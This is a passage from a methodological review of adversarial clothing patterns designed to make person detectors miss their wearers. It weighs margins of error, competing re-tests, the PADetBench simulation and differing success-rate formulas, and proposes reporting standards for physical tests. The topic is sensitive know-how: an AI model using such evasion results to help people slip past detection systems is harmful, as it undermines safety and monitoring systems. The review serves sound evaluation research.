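Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number per video, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same video. With ρ = 0, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With ρ = 0.1, the 192 frames are equivalent to about 47 independent ones, and the margin doubles to 10 points. With ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to only 12, and the margin is about 20 points. The paper doesn't report ρ. AdvCaT is clearly ahead of the outfit optimized without mesh distortions even at the widest margin, but a lead of five or ten points between two designs could easily be due to the choice of videos.

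The adversarial T-shirt, for example, scored differently in different scenes. In the 2019 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues report 59% against YOLOv2 for a person and location not used in the optimization, but only 47% outdoors. An unfamiliar setting should be harder, so the particular videos probably mattered more than whether the setting was new.

### Competitors' tests and an independent benchmark

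Most of the re-tests come from teams presenting a competing design. Their results aren't necessarily wrong, but these teams choose the test conditions and know best how to get good results from their own method. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, found that earlier patches became much less effective under every simulated physical change they applied, including brightness and rotation. The size of such a loss depends partly on how strong the tester makes the changes.

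The closest thing to an independent comparison is *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a simulation that tested 13 patterns for people, including AdvTexture, AdvCaT, the adversarial T-shirt and *DAP*, on 48 detectors. It used the driving simulator CARLA to show every pattern under the same 7,200 combinations of weather, camera position, location and figure. It also tested ordinary clothes and random noise. Most of the patterns had success rates below 20%, and AdvTexture was the most effective.

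These low rates have several possible causes. Lian and colleagues point to newer detectors and to harder conditions, such as night, fog and long distances. Attacks did work better when they removed those conditions, but they seem to have tested this with patterns for vehicles. They also argue that patterns for people do badly because they were optimized as flat patches. That doesn't explain why AdvCaT, which was optimized on a 3D figure, ranked below AdvTexture. AdvCaT's layout fits the cut pieces of one outfit, so moving it to the simulator's figures may have damaged the pattern.

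The benchmark also defines success differently:

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{recall with the pattern}}{\text{recall with ordinary clothes}}$$

The benchmark's formula excludes people whom the detector would have missed anyway. Huang and colleagues tested Sparse4D-v3, a detector for self-driving cars that combines images from several cameras and earlier frames. It missed 36.01% of people without any adversarial pattern and 42.59% with AdvTexture. The usual attack success rate is therefore 42.59%, while the benchmark's formula gives 1 − 57.41/63.99 ≈ 10%. If Lian and colleagues calculated recall in the standard way, it also counts boxes with very low confidence, which would reduce the success rates further.

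Huang and colleagues also tested AdvSerial with the benchmark's software. At a camera angle of 60 degrees on a sunny day, their five textures scored 29% to 46%, although AdvSerial had scored nearly 100% at angles up to 60 degrees in their other simulation. The distances were similar, but they don't clearly say which detector they used in either test. On a clear night the scores rose to between 54% and 79%, but the detector also missed 31% of people in ordinary clothes, compared with 6% in sunshine.

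No independent team appears to have printed several of these designs and filmed them under the same conditions.

### What a comparable test would report

*PADetBench* offers a good model for the controls, but it can't replace real fabric. A physical version would need garments of the same cut and material in each adversarial pattern, a random pattern with similar colours, and a plain colour. Every wearer would repeat the same movements in every garment. For the results to be comparable with later studies, the report would have to include:

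- the detector each print was optimized against, and the exact version and input size of every detector tested
- how much of the body the pattern covers, and whether the testers used the designers' file or made their own
- success rates at several confidence and IoU thresholds, next to the rates for the plain and random clothes
- separate results by camera height, distance, direction and movement
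- the number of wearers and videos, with margins of error that treat each wearer, not each frame, as the unit
- the length and frame rate of the clips, the whole-video rate, and the lengths of the runs of missed frames

Publishing every box from every frame would cover much of this, because other researchers could apply their own thresholds. They could start by rescoring the existing AdvTexture videos at an IoU threshold of 0.1, which would need no new clothes or wearers and would show how much of the Faster R-CNN shirt's 0.930 score came from misplaced boxes.
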